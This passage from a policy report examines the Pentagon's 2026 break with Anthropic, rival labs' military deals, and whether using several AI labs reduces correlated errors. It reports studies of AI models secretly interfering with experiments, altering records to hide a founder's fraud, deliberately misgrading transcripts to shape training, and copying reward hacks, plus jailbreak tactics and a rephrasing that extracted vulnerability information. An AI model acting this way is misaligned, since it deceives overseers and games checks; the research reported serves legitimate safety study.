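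Hegseth told Amodei at a meeting on February 24 that the Department "had many other vendors to choose from that have never raised" Anthropic's concerns, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He added that those vendors would never hold a veto over the Department.

He was exaggerating how easily he could replace Claude, which was still the only frontier model in regular classified use. But he had reason to expect substitutes soon. The day before the meeting, xAI had agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems for "all lawful uses", according to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk*. A Pentagon official said other labs were close to classified agreements too, according to Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. The six-month phase-out gave the Department time to get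 these other models working in classified systems.

Excluding Anthropic may have briefly strengthened the remaining labs. The Department needed OpenAI more in early March than in early February, which could help explain why it accepted tighter wording on surveillance only days after OpenAI had signed. Public criticism of OpenAI's first agreement probably mattered too, though there is no direct evidence of what persuaded the Department. By mid-June, however, the Department was saying that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", as Roytburg reported in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (2026).

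### What the rivals said and signed

A person involved in the February talks, apparently an official, told Axios that the dispute with Anthropic was helping to set expectations for the talks with OpenAI, Google and xAI. This is the most direct evidence that officials wanted the threat to influence other labs, but it doesn't show that the threat worked.

The timing suggests that the threat of exclusion can explain only part of what the rivals did. On February 24, three days before the ban, Michigan Public (2026) reported that all three had already agreed to let the military use their tools in any "lawful" scenario. For OpenAI and Google, this probably meant unclassified work. One source told Axios that the clause hardly mattered there, because people would mostly use the models to make PowerPoint slides. The harder talks, about classified work, were still going on when Hegseth gave Anthropic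 its ultimatum.

xAI probably needed no threat. Its founder, Elon Musk, had mocked the other labs' approaches to safety as "woke", and xAI was the only frontier lab to bid in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software. Its parent company, SpaceX, also depends heavily on good relations with the government. Since xAI's preferences and its finances both favored accepting the terms, its agreement is weak evidence about the effect of pressure.

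Altman said on television that OpenAI had the same red lines as Anthropic, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after the government moved against Claude, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Blacklisted, OpenAI Welcomed*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Secures Major Deal with Pentagon as Trump, Hegseth Condemn Anthropic* concluded that OpenAI had satisfied the government "without publicly breaking from its stated safety principles".

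A lab can thus keep a principle in public while accepting a weaker version of it in the contract. It keeps most of the trust and most of the government business as long as nobody closely compares the contract with the public statement. People did compare OpenAI's, and the company had to negotiate stronger wording within days. Outside scrutiny can therefore make giving in more damaging, at least for a lab that sells to the public and has published part of its contract.

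Google's choice is harder to explain. The government provides a small share of its parent company's sales, so Google could afford to refuse. It had also given up defense work before, when it left Project Maven, an effort to analyze drone footage with AI, after a damaging fight with its own engineers in 2018. Yet its reported terms in 2026 gave the Department more freedom than OpenAI's did. Google may have looked at Anthropic's treatment and decided that refusing would do it too much harm. It may also have wanted the classified work, or cared less about the restriction than it had in 2018. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

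More than 300 Google employees and more than 60 OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to insist on the same limits as Anthropic rather than undercut it, eWeek reported. If both companies had done so, xAI would have been the only main frontier lab left to the Department.

On March 13, OpenAI and Google employees also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but they acted in their personal capacities, so it didn't commit either company to anything. Neither the brief nor the letter prevented the deals. The letter's signers were a tiny share of Google's workforce, and a company can ignore a letter more easily than resignations.

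Four trade associations warned in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed on April 22, that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government work was worth the risk. They argued that the Department had turned a dispute over commercial terms into a security finding without following the required steps, and so had added an "unbounded risk" to every company's decision. In the comparison, C had become larger and p much harder to estimate.

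A company that makes this calculation can accept the government's terms or stop selling to it. Nine days after the brief, the Department announced its classified agreements with eight companies, so the largest suppliers weren't leaving. The warning may still hold for smaller firms, which could lose more from a designation and would attract less attention if they didn't bid.

### The case that this is ordinary competition

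Buyers normally prefer suppliers who accept their terms. A usage limit works like a higher price, because the Department gets less for its money. A rival that offers an equally good model without the limit has made the better offer and should win the contract. On this view, the labs' concessions show that competition is benefiting taxpayers, and a lab that loses a contract over its principles has simply given up revenue to keep them.

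The Department also had reason to worry about giving way, because a supplier that wins one concession can ask for another, especially if it's the only supplier. The Department's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the D.C. Circuit that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*.

Anthropic accepted much of this. Its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the court that if the government didn't trust the model, it could simply decline to do business with Anthropic. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, told Metz that the correct response was "to just cancel the contract and walk away".

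The two sides therefore agree about the first row of the table, where the lab loses only the government's own business. They disagree about the other two rows, where the government also frightens the lab's private customers. That goes beyond ordinary competition, because a normal buyer who dislikes a seller's terms can't label the seller a security threat. The government answers that it needed to act quickly and was concerned about trust, so it was doing more than rejecting an offer.

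But competition alone can lead labs to drop restrictions. The 30% lab would drop its limit if it faced a 7% chance of losing its contracts, even if no official threatened it. If labs come to depend on military sales, the Department may get the terms it wants without issuing another designation.

### Political speech as a commercial risk

Labs face a similar choice about what to say on AI policy. In October 2025, months before the ban, the White House AI adviser David Sacks responded to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was scaring people into passing rules that suited it. He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make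 It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025).

Anthropic has also tried to show that it can work with the administration. In a statement on American AI leadership, Amodei supported Trump's efforts to expand energy supply, recalled a good conversation with him, and pointed out that the company's advisory council included senior officials from Trump's first administration. Anthropic has hired lobbyists too, including the Washington firm Fierce Government Relations, though the lobbying registration doesn't show what they achieved.

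In the internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei explained the ban by saying that the Department disfavored Anthropic because it hadn't supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had held to its red lines. Amodei was not a neutral observer. Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI policy, held a similar view, telling Metz that the Pentagon seemed to dislike Anthropic's "general political vibe". Ball's service in the administration makes his opinion harder to dismiss, though he also joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

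#### The June export controls

The government's next major action against Anthropic came from the Commerce Department. On June 12, Anthropic announced that it was taking its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline because Commerce had barred foreign nationals from using them. According to media reports that Roytburg summarizes, Amazon researchers had got Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and Amazon took the finding to the White House.

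Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter arguing that any model built to write secure code would have this ability. One of them, Chris Wysopal, complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how the government was judging the danger.

If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the government had singled Anthropic out for a weakness other labs shared. Hegseth's reaction added to that impression. He wrote that his department had kicked Anthropic out "forever" and that every passing day proved it right. But a different department imposed the controls, and his satisfaction doesn't show that he was involved. Officials also had a specific technical concern, which reportedly came from one of Anthropic's largest investors. Semafor reported that Anthropic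 had brushed off White House warnings about Fable's safeguards.

Amazon's part in this suggests that competition could also matter when a company reports a rival's flaw to the government, because such a report can now raise the rival's chance of losing its product for weeks. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, but it also builds its own models and sells others through its cloud. The analyst David Linthicum told Roytburg that Amazon would often see Anthropic as the enemy. Nothing public shows that Amazon acted to hurt a competitor, and it may simply have been alarmed by what its researchers found.

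Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the controls. About two weeks after they began, Lutnick cleared Mythos for release. Commerce eased the restrictions and Anthropic put the models back into service, according to The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026). Lutnick later praised the company for doing as it was asked, so other labs could reasonably conclude that cooperation gets restrictions lifted. Linthicum predicted that OpenAI might hesitate before releasing its next model.

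#### What Anthropic told investors

By October, Anthropic was treating its advocacy as a business risk. It wrote in its prospectus that its public positions and its executives' statements had drawn criticism from "influential political figures" and might draw more. It warned of investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026). Anthropic didn't name Trump, but Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes Axios as saying the subtext was clear.

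The evidence that Anthropic's views caused its treatment is stronger for some actions than for others:

| Action | Reason given or reported | Evidence of a link to Anthropic's views |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order and Hegseth's post, February | Anthropic refused the contract terms | Strong: both men attacked its ideology, and Lin found retaliation |
| Designation under the 2018 law, March | Anthropic could restrict or alter its models | Disputed: the D.C. Circuit majority rejected the retaliation claim |
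| Export controls, June | Users could get around Fable's safeguards | Indirect: Anthropic's claim that rival models could do the same |

Anthropic also listed an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission among its risks, but that alone doesn't show that its politics prompted the inquiry.

A lab would struggle to quantify the political risk because the mood changes so quickly. In April, Trump said a deal between Anthropic and the Pentagon was "possible", according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*. In September, he mocked Amodei online as a "perfect little angel" and also had a private dinner with him.

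*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it had taken part in politics through contributions, advocacy and support for political organizations, and would probably continue. Contributions may gain a lab allies or provoke its opponents, but tying them to a particular contract would be guesswork.

Lansing suspects that Anthropic wants to keep control of regulation. He points to a bill it was quietly promoting in Congress, which would have let the government block a model's release if there was an imminent risk that the model would kill more than 50 people. Anthropic told investors that the rules it supports would apply to it too and could slow its growth. Both could be true, since a rule can burden every lab and still suit the one best prepared for it.

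The threat may also affect what labs publish about their own models. Anthropic warned that regulators had used its disclosures as a basis for scrutinizing it more closely than "less transparent competitors." It can withstand that scrutiny better than most labs because it has $17 billion in quarterly revenue and its founders control most shareholder votes. A lab that depended on government sales would have a stronger reason not to disclose its models' failures. Outsiders would find this hard to detect because they wouldn't know what research the lab had withheld.

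## Judging whether several labs with different approaches to alignment are worth having

Pressure on labs to accept the same terms would matter less if their models behaved alike anyway. The case for keeping labs with different approaches to alignment rests on four claims made by different people.

One claim is that models from different labs fail in different places. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that independently developed overseers may have different blind spots, but that models trained on similar text by similar methods will still share many failures. A related claim is that the models can check each other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, expect such checking to matter more as models improve, because mistakes will be harder for people to spot and people will leave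 more of the checking to AI.

Having several labs also lets people compare methods in practice. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and said this would help businesses choose between them.

Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) warns against relying on either the Pentagon or Anthropic to look after the public. If that is right, no single company or official should have the power to decide every use of AI.

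Washington Technology's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026) reports Emil Michael's narrower case against depending on one model. He wanted protection against losing a supplier, which eight companies would provide even if they all trained their models the same way. The Department therefore gets variety in alignment only as a side effect of seeking several suppliers.

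### How the labs' models differ

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document on how their models should behave (Claude's Constitution and the OpenAI Model Spec). According to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026), Google has published nothing comparable for Gemini.

OpenAI's spec and Anthropic's constitution agree on a lot. Suppose a model working for a company finds that its user is committing fraud. Under OpenAI's spec, it should refuse to help but must not act as "an enforcer of laws or morality". Under Anthropic's constitution, it should raise concerns or decline to continue, and it must not secretly sabotage the work. Under both, the model should stop helping and leave it to people to expose the fraud.

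An agency can't assume that a lab's public rules fully describe the version of a model it supplies to the government. Nossel's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* argues that Claude has two faces, one bound by its constitution and another that will do "just about anything the Pentagon says". That overstates the difference, since Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business over two things it would not allow.

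The models differ more in practice than on paper. Lynch and colleagues tested 14 models from six labs in simulated workplaces, running each scenario 20 times per model. In one scenario, managers at an AI company have overruled a research agent's ethical concerns about an experiment. In another, the founder of a failing start-up wants help hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from investors.

Models also graded transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction. The correct grade was "non-compliant", but the models learned that this grade would help train future models not to refuse. Each model graded 90 times.

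| Model | Interfered with the experiment | Did so secretly | Altered records to hide the payment | Gave the wrong grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1% |

None of the three did best on every test. xAI's Grok 4.3 interfered with the experiment in only three runs but altered the founder's records in 19. An obedient model may be the easiest to direct, but it may also be the most useful to a dishonest user.

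The grading result is the best evidence that a model from another lab can be a useful check. Gemini got almost every case right, while Claude Opus 4.8 had an error rate of 74%. That rate fell to 3% when the researchers told Claude that the other grade would be the one to discourage, so its grade depended on what the grade would be used for. An agency that relied on one Claude model to grade another could miss this.

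These figures are too rough to rank the labs, because twenty runs is a small sample and the researchers developed the scenarios by looking for failures in particular models. They also chose transcripts about AI welfare and surveillance, which Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so transcripts on other subjects might have exposed failures in Gemini or GPT. Two of the five authors work at Anthropic, which makes the unflattering result about Claude easier to believe.

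*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) also found real differences. It tested twelve frontier models on more than 300,000 scenarios in which two values conflicted, and model families consistently ranked the values differently. Where the models disagreed most, they broke their developers' written rules 5 to 13 times as often. A lab can use that disagreement to find where its own rules are unclear, but only if it has other labs' models to compare.

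A lab's name is an imperfect guide to how its models behave. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) scored models on four behavioral scales. Three Anthropic models from different generations differed by at most 0.22 points on any scale, while three Meta models differed by up to 1.19. Its country is an even poorer guide. *Not a Monolith* (2026) compared how often agents from four Chinese labs settled into aggressive strategies, and found a wider gap among those labs than between the Chinese and Western averages.

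Variety across the market also doesn't help someone who uses only one model. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) found no evidence that priorities in medical decisions varied less among frontier models than among a panel of physicians. But a patient is affected only by the model their clinic has installed. Similarly, an officer whose software includes only ChatGPT gets no second opinion from Google's model, even though the Department also has a contract with Google.

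### The arithmetic of two models

Suppose two models each judge whether an intelligence report describes a threat, and each is wrong with probability p. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always err together. The probability that both are wrong about the same report is:

p² + r·p(1−p)

Two models can both be wrong by coincidence or because they have similar weaknesses. If each model is wrong 5% of the time, both are wrong 0.25% of the time when their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0) and about 2.6% of the time when the correlation is r = 0.5.

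If the agency runs both models on 10,000 reports and a person looks at every disagreement, the results are:

| Correlation r | Both wrong, so nobody notices | One wrong, so a person decides | At least one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 950 | 975 |
| 0.25 | 144 | 712 | 856 |
| 0.5 | 263 | 475 | 738 |
| 1 | 500 | 0 | 500 |

A single model would make 500 mistakes that nobody notices. Even at r = 0.5, adding a second model cuts the number of unnoticed mistakes almost in half, but someone then has to resolve 475 disagreements.

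The last column matters when either model can do the harm alone. Suppose two models have access to the same secret files, and each has a 5% chance of leaking them. If they fail independently, the chance of a leak is 9.75%. With eight such models, it would be about 34%. The risk is lower when models tend to fail together, because there are fewer separate occasions for a leak.

This reverse case applies only if each added model creates a new chance of failure. If the agency divides the same 10,000 reports between two equally good models, it should still expect 500 mistakes. A second lab therefore reduces risk when its model has to agree before anything happens, and increases it when its model can act alone.

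### How often models make the same mistakes

The benefit of a second lab depends on how much lower r is between labs than within one. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. In a larger comparison of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

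These percentages show how often comparing two models' answers would miss a shared failure, since two different wrong answers would at least alert someone to a problem. They aren't values of r, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong.

Kim and colleagues also found that, on the first set of questions, having the same developer raised models' agreement on wrong answers by about two percentage points, while a moderately more accurate model (one standard deviation above average) raised it by more than five. Buying from a different lab therefore helps a little, but the best models, which the government most wants, tend to make the most similar mistakes.

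Goel and colleagues reached a similar result with a different measure. They sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with similarly accurate models from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from a Llama model from Meta, although the Llama model was more accurate on a test with known answers.

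Both studies used models that are now old. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) provide newer evidence that fits the formula directly in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They asked 15 open models from five families to judge whether statements were true, and read the answers from the models' internal activity. With one reading method, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families.

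With those correlations and the 5% error rate from the earlier example, two models from the same family would both be wrong on 196 of 10,000 reports, and two from different families on about 149. Most of the benefit comes from having any second model, which cuts the unnoticed mistakes from 500 to 196. Choosing one from another family prevents only about 47 more. If that model were wrong 8% of the time instead of 5%, the two would miss 194 mistakes, almost as many as two models from the same family.

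Gorbett and colleagues' results were just as modest. Two models from the same family both accepted the same false statement 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another method of reading the models, the rate was slightly higher across families. The tests covered only open models, so the most advanced closed ones might differ more, though the earlier studies suggest the opposite.

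The benefit of adding labs shrinks quickly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula treats n votes with average correlation r as equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n−1)r) independent votes, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. At the same correlation, two labs would be worth 1.4 independent votes, four labs 1.8, and any number of labs no more than about 2.6.

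When all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never all have been wrong together. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and some of the questions were ambiguous, so a few of the answers counted as wrong may be reasonable disagreements.

The panel was no better than its best member, or only barely. A test of 15 models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had the same outcome:

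| Task | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first dataset | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second dataset | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% |

For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but a vote couldn't identify which model was right. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

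*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) is more encouraging. It repeats a 1986 experiment in which programmers separately wrote software to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, but uses AI coding agents built on models from several companies instead of human programmers. The researchers ran 48 of the agents' programs on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been unrelated. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the instructions.

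Voting still helped a lot. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a group of three failed 131 times. About 68% of the possible groups of three never failed in the test.

Ron and colleagues compared groups with the average program, while Kohli compared the panel with the best judge, so their results don't necessarily conflict. If an agency knows which model is best for a job, it may do better to use that one alone. In war, it often won't know in advance, because the failures it most fears are rare and the conditions are new. Variety is more useful for protecting the agency against a bad choice of model than for improving on the best model's performance.

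The overlap also varies by subject. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that every model failed the same 5.2% of questions on one mathematics test, so no method of choosing among their answers could have helped with those. On a graduate-level science test, each of the 130 questions checked was answered correctly by at least one model. The overlap was much larger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. An intelligence agency that asked all three for a forecast would have learned little more than it could from one.

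### Whether the variety is too shallow to help

One plausible cause of the similarity is that many labs train models to predict the next word on overlapping collections of web pages, then use similar alignment methods, as *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) explains. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI-written software, adds that companies may copy abilities from the same existing models and judge their progress with the same tests. It concludes that vendors' names are weak evidence of independence, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about counting providers.

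This objection is strong for mistakes of fact and reasoning, which most of these studies measure, but weaker for alignment. Two labs can train on the same web pages and still teach their models to respond differently to fraud, surveillance or an order the model treats as wrong. Lynch and colleagues found much larger differences than the small effect of changing developer in Kim and colleagues' data would suggest. The two studies measured different things, so this comparison is only suggestive. But if it's right, a second lab is a better safeguard against a model that misbehaves than against one that makes mistakes of fact or reasoning.

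An agency can also measure the overlap before it pays for a second supplier. It could run both models on a sample of its own past cases, check the answers, and calculate r. It would have to repeat the test whenever either lab replaced its model.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic learned by testing each other

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models.

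One test shows how two good models can have different weaknesses. OpenAI told each model to act as a mathematics tutor who guides students without giving them the answer, then tried to talk it into breaking the rule. Anthropic's Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to outside authority or sympathy, such as a policy change from a program director or a student with an urgent exam, while OpenAI's o3 was more likely to give in. But o3 resisted when a user claimed that the tutoring rules had changed during the conversation, a tactic that often worked on Sonnet 4. A system that required both models to agree would have stopped many attacks that got past one of them.

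The most effective prompt, a calm message from someone posing as a fellow tutor, fooled all but one of the models tested. An attacker who knows that an agency uses models from two labs can look for a prompt that works on both, so r may be higher in an attack than in ordinary cases.

The labs had also made different choices about how their models should handle uncertainty. When OpenAI tested the models on factual questions without web search, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of them. The OpenAI models answered far more often, so they gave more right answers and more wrong ones. A single lab's policy would suit only one of two jobs, since an analyst looking for leads might prefer the OpenAI models, while an analyst checking a target would probably prefer a model that declines to answer when uncertain.

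OpenAI found much less difference between the two companies' models in scheming, which includes lying about work and deliberately doing it badly. Across 13 simulated tasks, each run 100 times, there was almost no overall difference between the companies, although individual models varied. OpenAI cautioned against direct comparisons because it had developed nearly all the tasks by looking for failures in its own smaller models. Still, the result suggests that different published rules don't guarantee different behavior under pressure.

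According to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models found no serious misalignment, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, including attacks with biological weapons. Soon afterwards, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use. Labs learn from testing each other, but each can cut off a competitor's access, so these tests are hard to depend on unless a customer or regulator requires them.

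### Agents that copy each other's cheating

The formula treats r as fixed, but it can rise when models see each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty and would reject correct code. Vaid told them not to cheat and to report any problem they couldn't solve as written. The paper covers 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

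When working alone, 7% of the Luna agents cheated. In teams whose members could read each other's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Having a second model check the work didn't stop cheating from spreading. Vaid had an AI reviewer read the submissions, and it approved only one of the 172 that cheated. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better, cutting the share of cheaters in the networks from 30% to 12% after three rounds.

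The lab that made a model seemed to affect whether it cheated. Every OpenAI model in the experiments cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, and so did two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This suggests that agents from a second lab could slow the spread of cheating, especially if they also warned the others.

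That conclusion needs more evidence, because every agent in the large networks used the same model. Vaid also cites a different study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so an agency shouldn't treat one lab as immune. It would be safer to keep the models' work separate until each has answered, since using two labs provides little protection once one model's bad example can influence the other.

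### Competition, haste and the least careful lab

More labs also means more companies racing to sell. A lab that spends an extra month on testing may lose a contract to one that doesn't, and Hegseth's goal of using new models within 30 days of release adds to that pressure. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all gradually reversed earlier bans on military use since 2024. The reversals suggest that a restriction is hard to keep when competitors drop theirs, though they don't prove that the labs test less carefully.

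A single lab would face less of this pressure, but outsiders would have nothing to compare it with. The same index gives some evidence that labs also compete on safety. OpenAI took the lead in assessing risks after it broadened its tests and worked with more outside evaluators, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. Competition on safety works only if customers care about the results. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade in July, and the Pentagon added its Grok model to GenAI.mil the following month.

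One objection to having several labs is that the least careful one largely determines the overall risk. Suppose a careful lab's model has a 1% chance of causing a serious leak in a year, and a careless lab's model has a 10% chance. If both have the same access and their failures are unrelated, the chance of at least one leak is 10.9%. Almost all of that risk comes from the careless lab, and adding other careful labs would not reduce it.

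The government can partly answer this by refusing to approve a lab that falls below a minimum standard, since it can want several approaches to alignment without accepting every one. The Pentagon has much less control over dangers outside government systems, such as a public model that helps someone build a weapon. China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral also failed the index, and they would keep releasing models whichever American labs the Pentagon chose.

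### Whether armed forces can work with models that behave differently

A commander needs to know what a system will do when given an order. If one model carries out an instruction that another refuses, staff who move between systems may be surprised at a critical moment. Reason's *Pentagon Awards up to $200 Million to AI Companies* objected in 2025 that some of the labs' "ideological constitutions and ambiguous alignment" should worry any government. It singled out Anthropic and xAI, whose approaches differ about as much as any two American labs' do.

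Using only one lab's models would make systems more alike, but not necessarily predictable. In Lynch and colleagues' fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 behaved differently across runs with the same setup. It helped the founder deceive investors in some runs, and in another it sent the investors warnings from his laptop after he had told it to stop.

The military can get most of the predictability it needs by choosing one model version for each system, testing it with the people who will use it, and leaving it unchanged until the next round of tests. Different systems can then run different labs' models. This costs more in training and testing, and makes least sense for systems that the same officers use side by side. But if one lab supplied all the models, a fault like Gemini 3.1 Pro's secret interference could appear in every system at once.

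The military's need for predictability also conflicts with the idea that no single judgment should decide every use of AI. If one lab's model can stop an operation by refusing, the lab has some of the control that the Department objects to, but if officials can send the same request to another model, the refusal only delays them. Schneier on Security describes the leading models as virtually tied, with users preferring the best one to a lower-ranked rival only about six times in ten. Officials would therefore often lose little by switching.

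Variety among labs protects the government from any one company's judgment much better than it protects the public from the government's own judgment. A model's refusal might still make an official reconsider, or leave a record that an inspector could later find. But it can't substitute for a law, because the official needs only one capable model that will comply.

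## Buying so that no single supplier is indispensable

An agency can switch models quickly only if it prepared to do so when it bought the first one. In February 2026, the Pentagon had one frontier model in regular classified use and no tested replacement. A few years earlier, it had run into a different problem when it tried to buy cloud computing from a single company.

### The Pentagon's cloud contracts

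In October 2019, the Pentagon chose Microsoft as the only supplier for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a ten-year cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon meant to store vast amounts of classified data on it and use AI to speed up its war planning, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cancels disputed JEDI cloud contract with Microsoft* (2021). One cloud would have been simpler to secure than several and kept the data in one place. But lawmakers and experts had long criticized the winner-take-all design, according to NWPB's *Pentagon Scraps $10 Billion Contract With Microsoft, Bitterly Contested By Amazon*.

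Amazon sued over the award to Microsoft. It argued that officials had overlooked Microsoft's failures to meet the requirements because Trump saw Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, as his "political enemy", according to Fortune's *Pentagon discards $10 billion cloud deal awarded to Microsoft* (2021). The Pentagon denied this accusation. In April 2020, its inspector general found no evidence of White House interference, but the White House had limited what officials could tell investigators. Oracle had also sued, but it lost because it wouldn't have qualified for the contract even if the Pentagon had made no mistakes.

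In April 2021, a judge refused to dismiss key parts of Amazon's case. The Pentagon canceled JEDI that July, saying the contract no longer met its needs, according to PilieroMazza's *DOD Cancels $10 Billion JEDI Contract, Takes New Direction on Cloud*. No court decided whether Trump had influenced the award.

The Pentagon replaced JEDI with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. John Sherman, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, called it a "bridge" to a fully competitive purchase that he hoped to make by early 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft, Amazon to Split Contract as $10 Billion Deal Canceled*. In December 2022, more than three years after the JEDI award, the Pentagon awarded the new contract to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which compete for individual orders under a shared ceiling of $9 billion.

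A company that loses a winner-take-all contract worth $10 billion has much more reason to sue than one that loses a single order among many, and if the president has publicly shown dislike for its owner, it can argue that the decision was biased. Splitting the work among four companies doesn't stop officials from excluding one for political reasons, but the other three can keep working. However, each order usually goes to one company, so an office that has put all its data in one of the four clouds may find it almost as hard to leave as it would have found JEDI.

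### From one model to eight companies

The Pentagon made a similar change with AI in about two months. After the break with Anthropic in late February, it announced agreements on May 1 with eight companies for its classified networks. The number overstates how many independent models it gained:

| Companies | Main contribution |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google, SpaceX | Their own frontier models (ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok) |
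| Nvidia, Reflection | Open models, and in Nvidia's case chips |
| Microsoft, AWS, Oracle | Cloud computing, mostly to run other companies' models |

Microsoft and AWS train some models of their own, but DefenseScoop reported that Emil Michael described them to CNBC as "infrastructure companies". So the Department went from one frontier lab to three, or to five model developers if developers of open models count. It lost Claude in the process, so the net gain was two frontier labs. Models from different labs also make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the gain further when the purpose is to catch errors.

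The cloud companies are still useful, because a model can't be used if the only cloud that runs it fails. An official should therefore count suppliers separately for each part of a system. A system with three models on one cloud, all reached through Palantir's software, depends on a single company for its cloud and on Palantir for access to the models.

Approval of a model also doesn't show how much people use it. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) cite reports that the military is relying more broadly on OpenAI. Writing in late October, they doubted that the military had found an adequate replacement for Claude. At least some of the reports they cite on the difficulty of removing Claude date from March, before most of the work had moved. But if most of that work went to OpenAI, the Department may have replaced its dependence on Anthropic with dependence on OpenAI.

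Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, sees a benefit, unrelated to disputes, in using several models. She told DefenseScoop that people who can compare several models' answers learn faster that the models don't all work the same way. She wants the Pentagon to train its staff not to rely too heavily on any of them.

### What a second supplier costs

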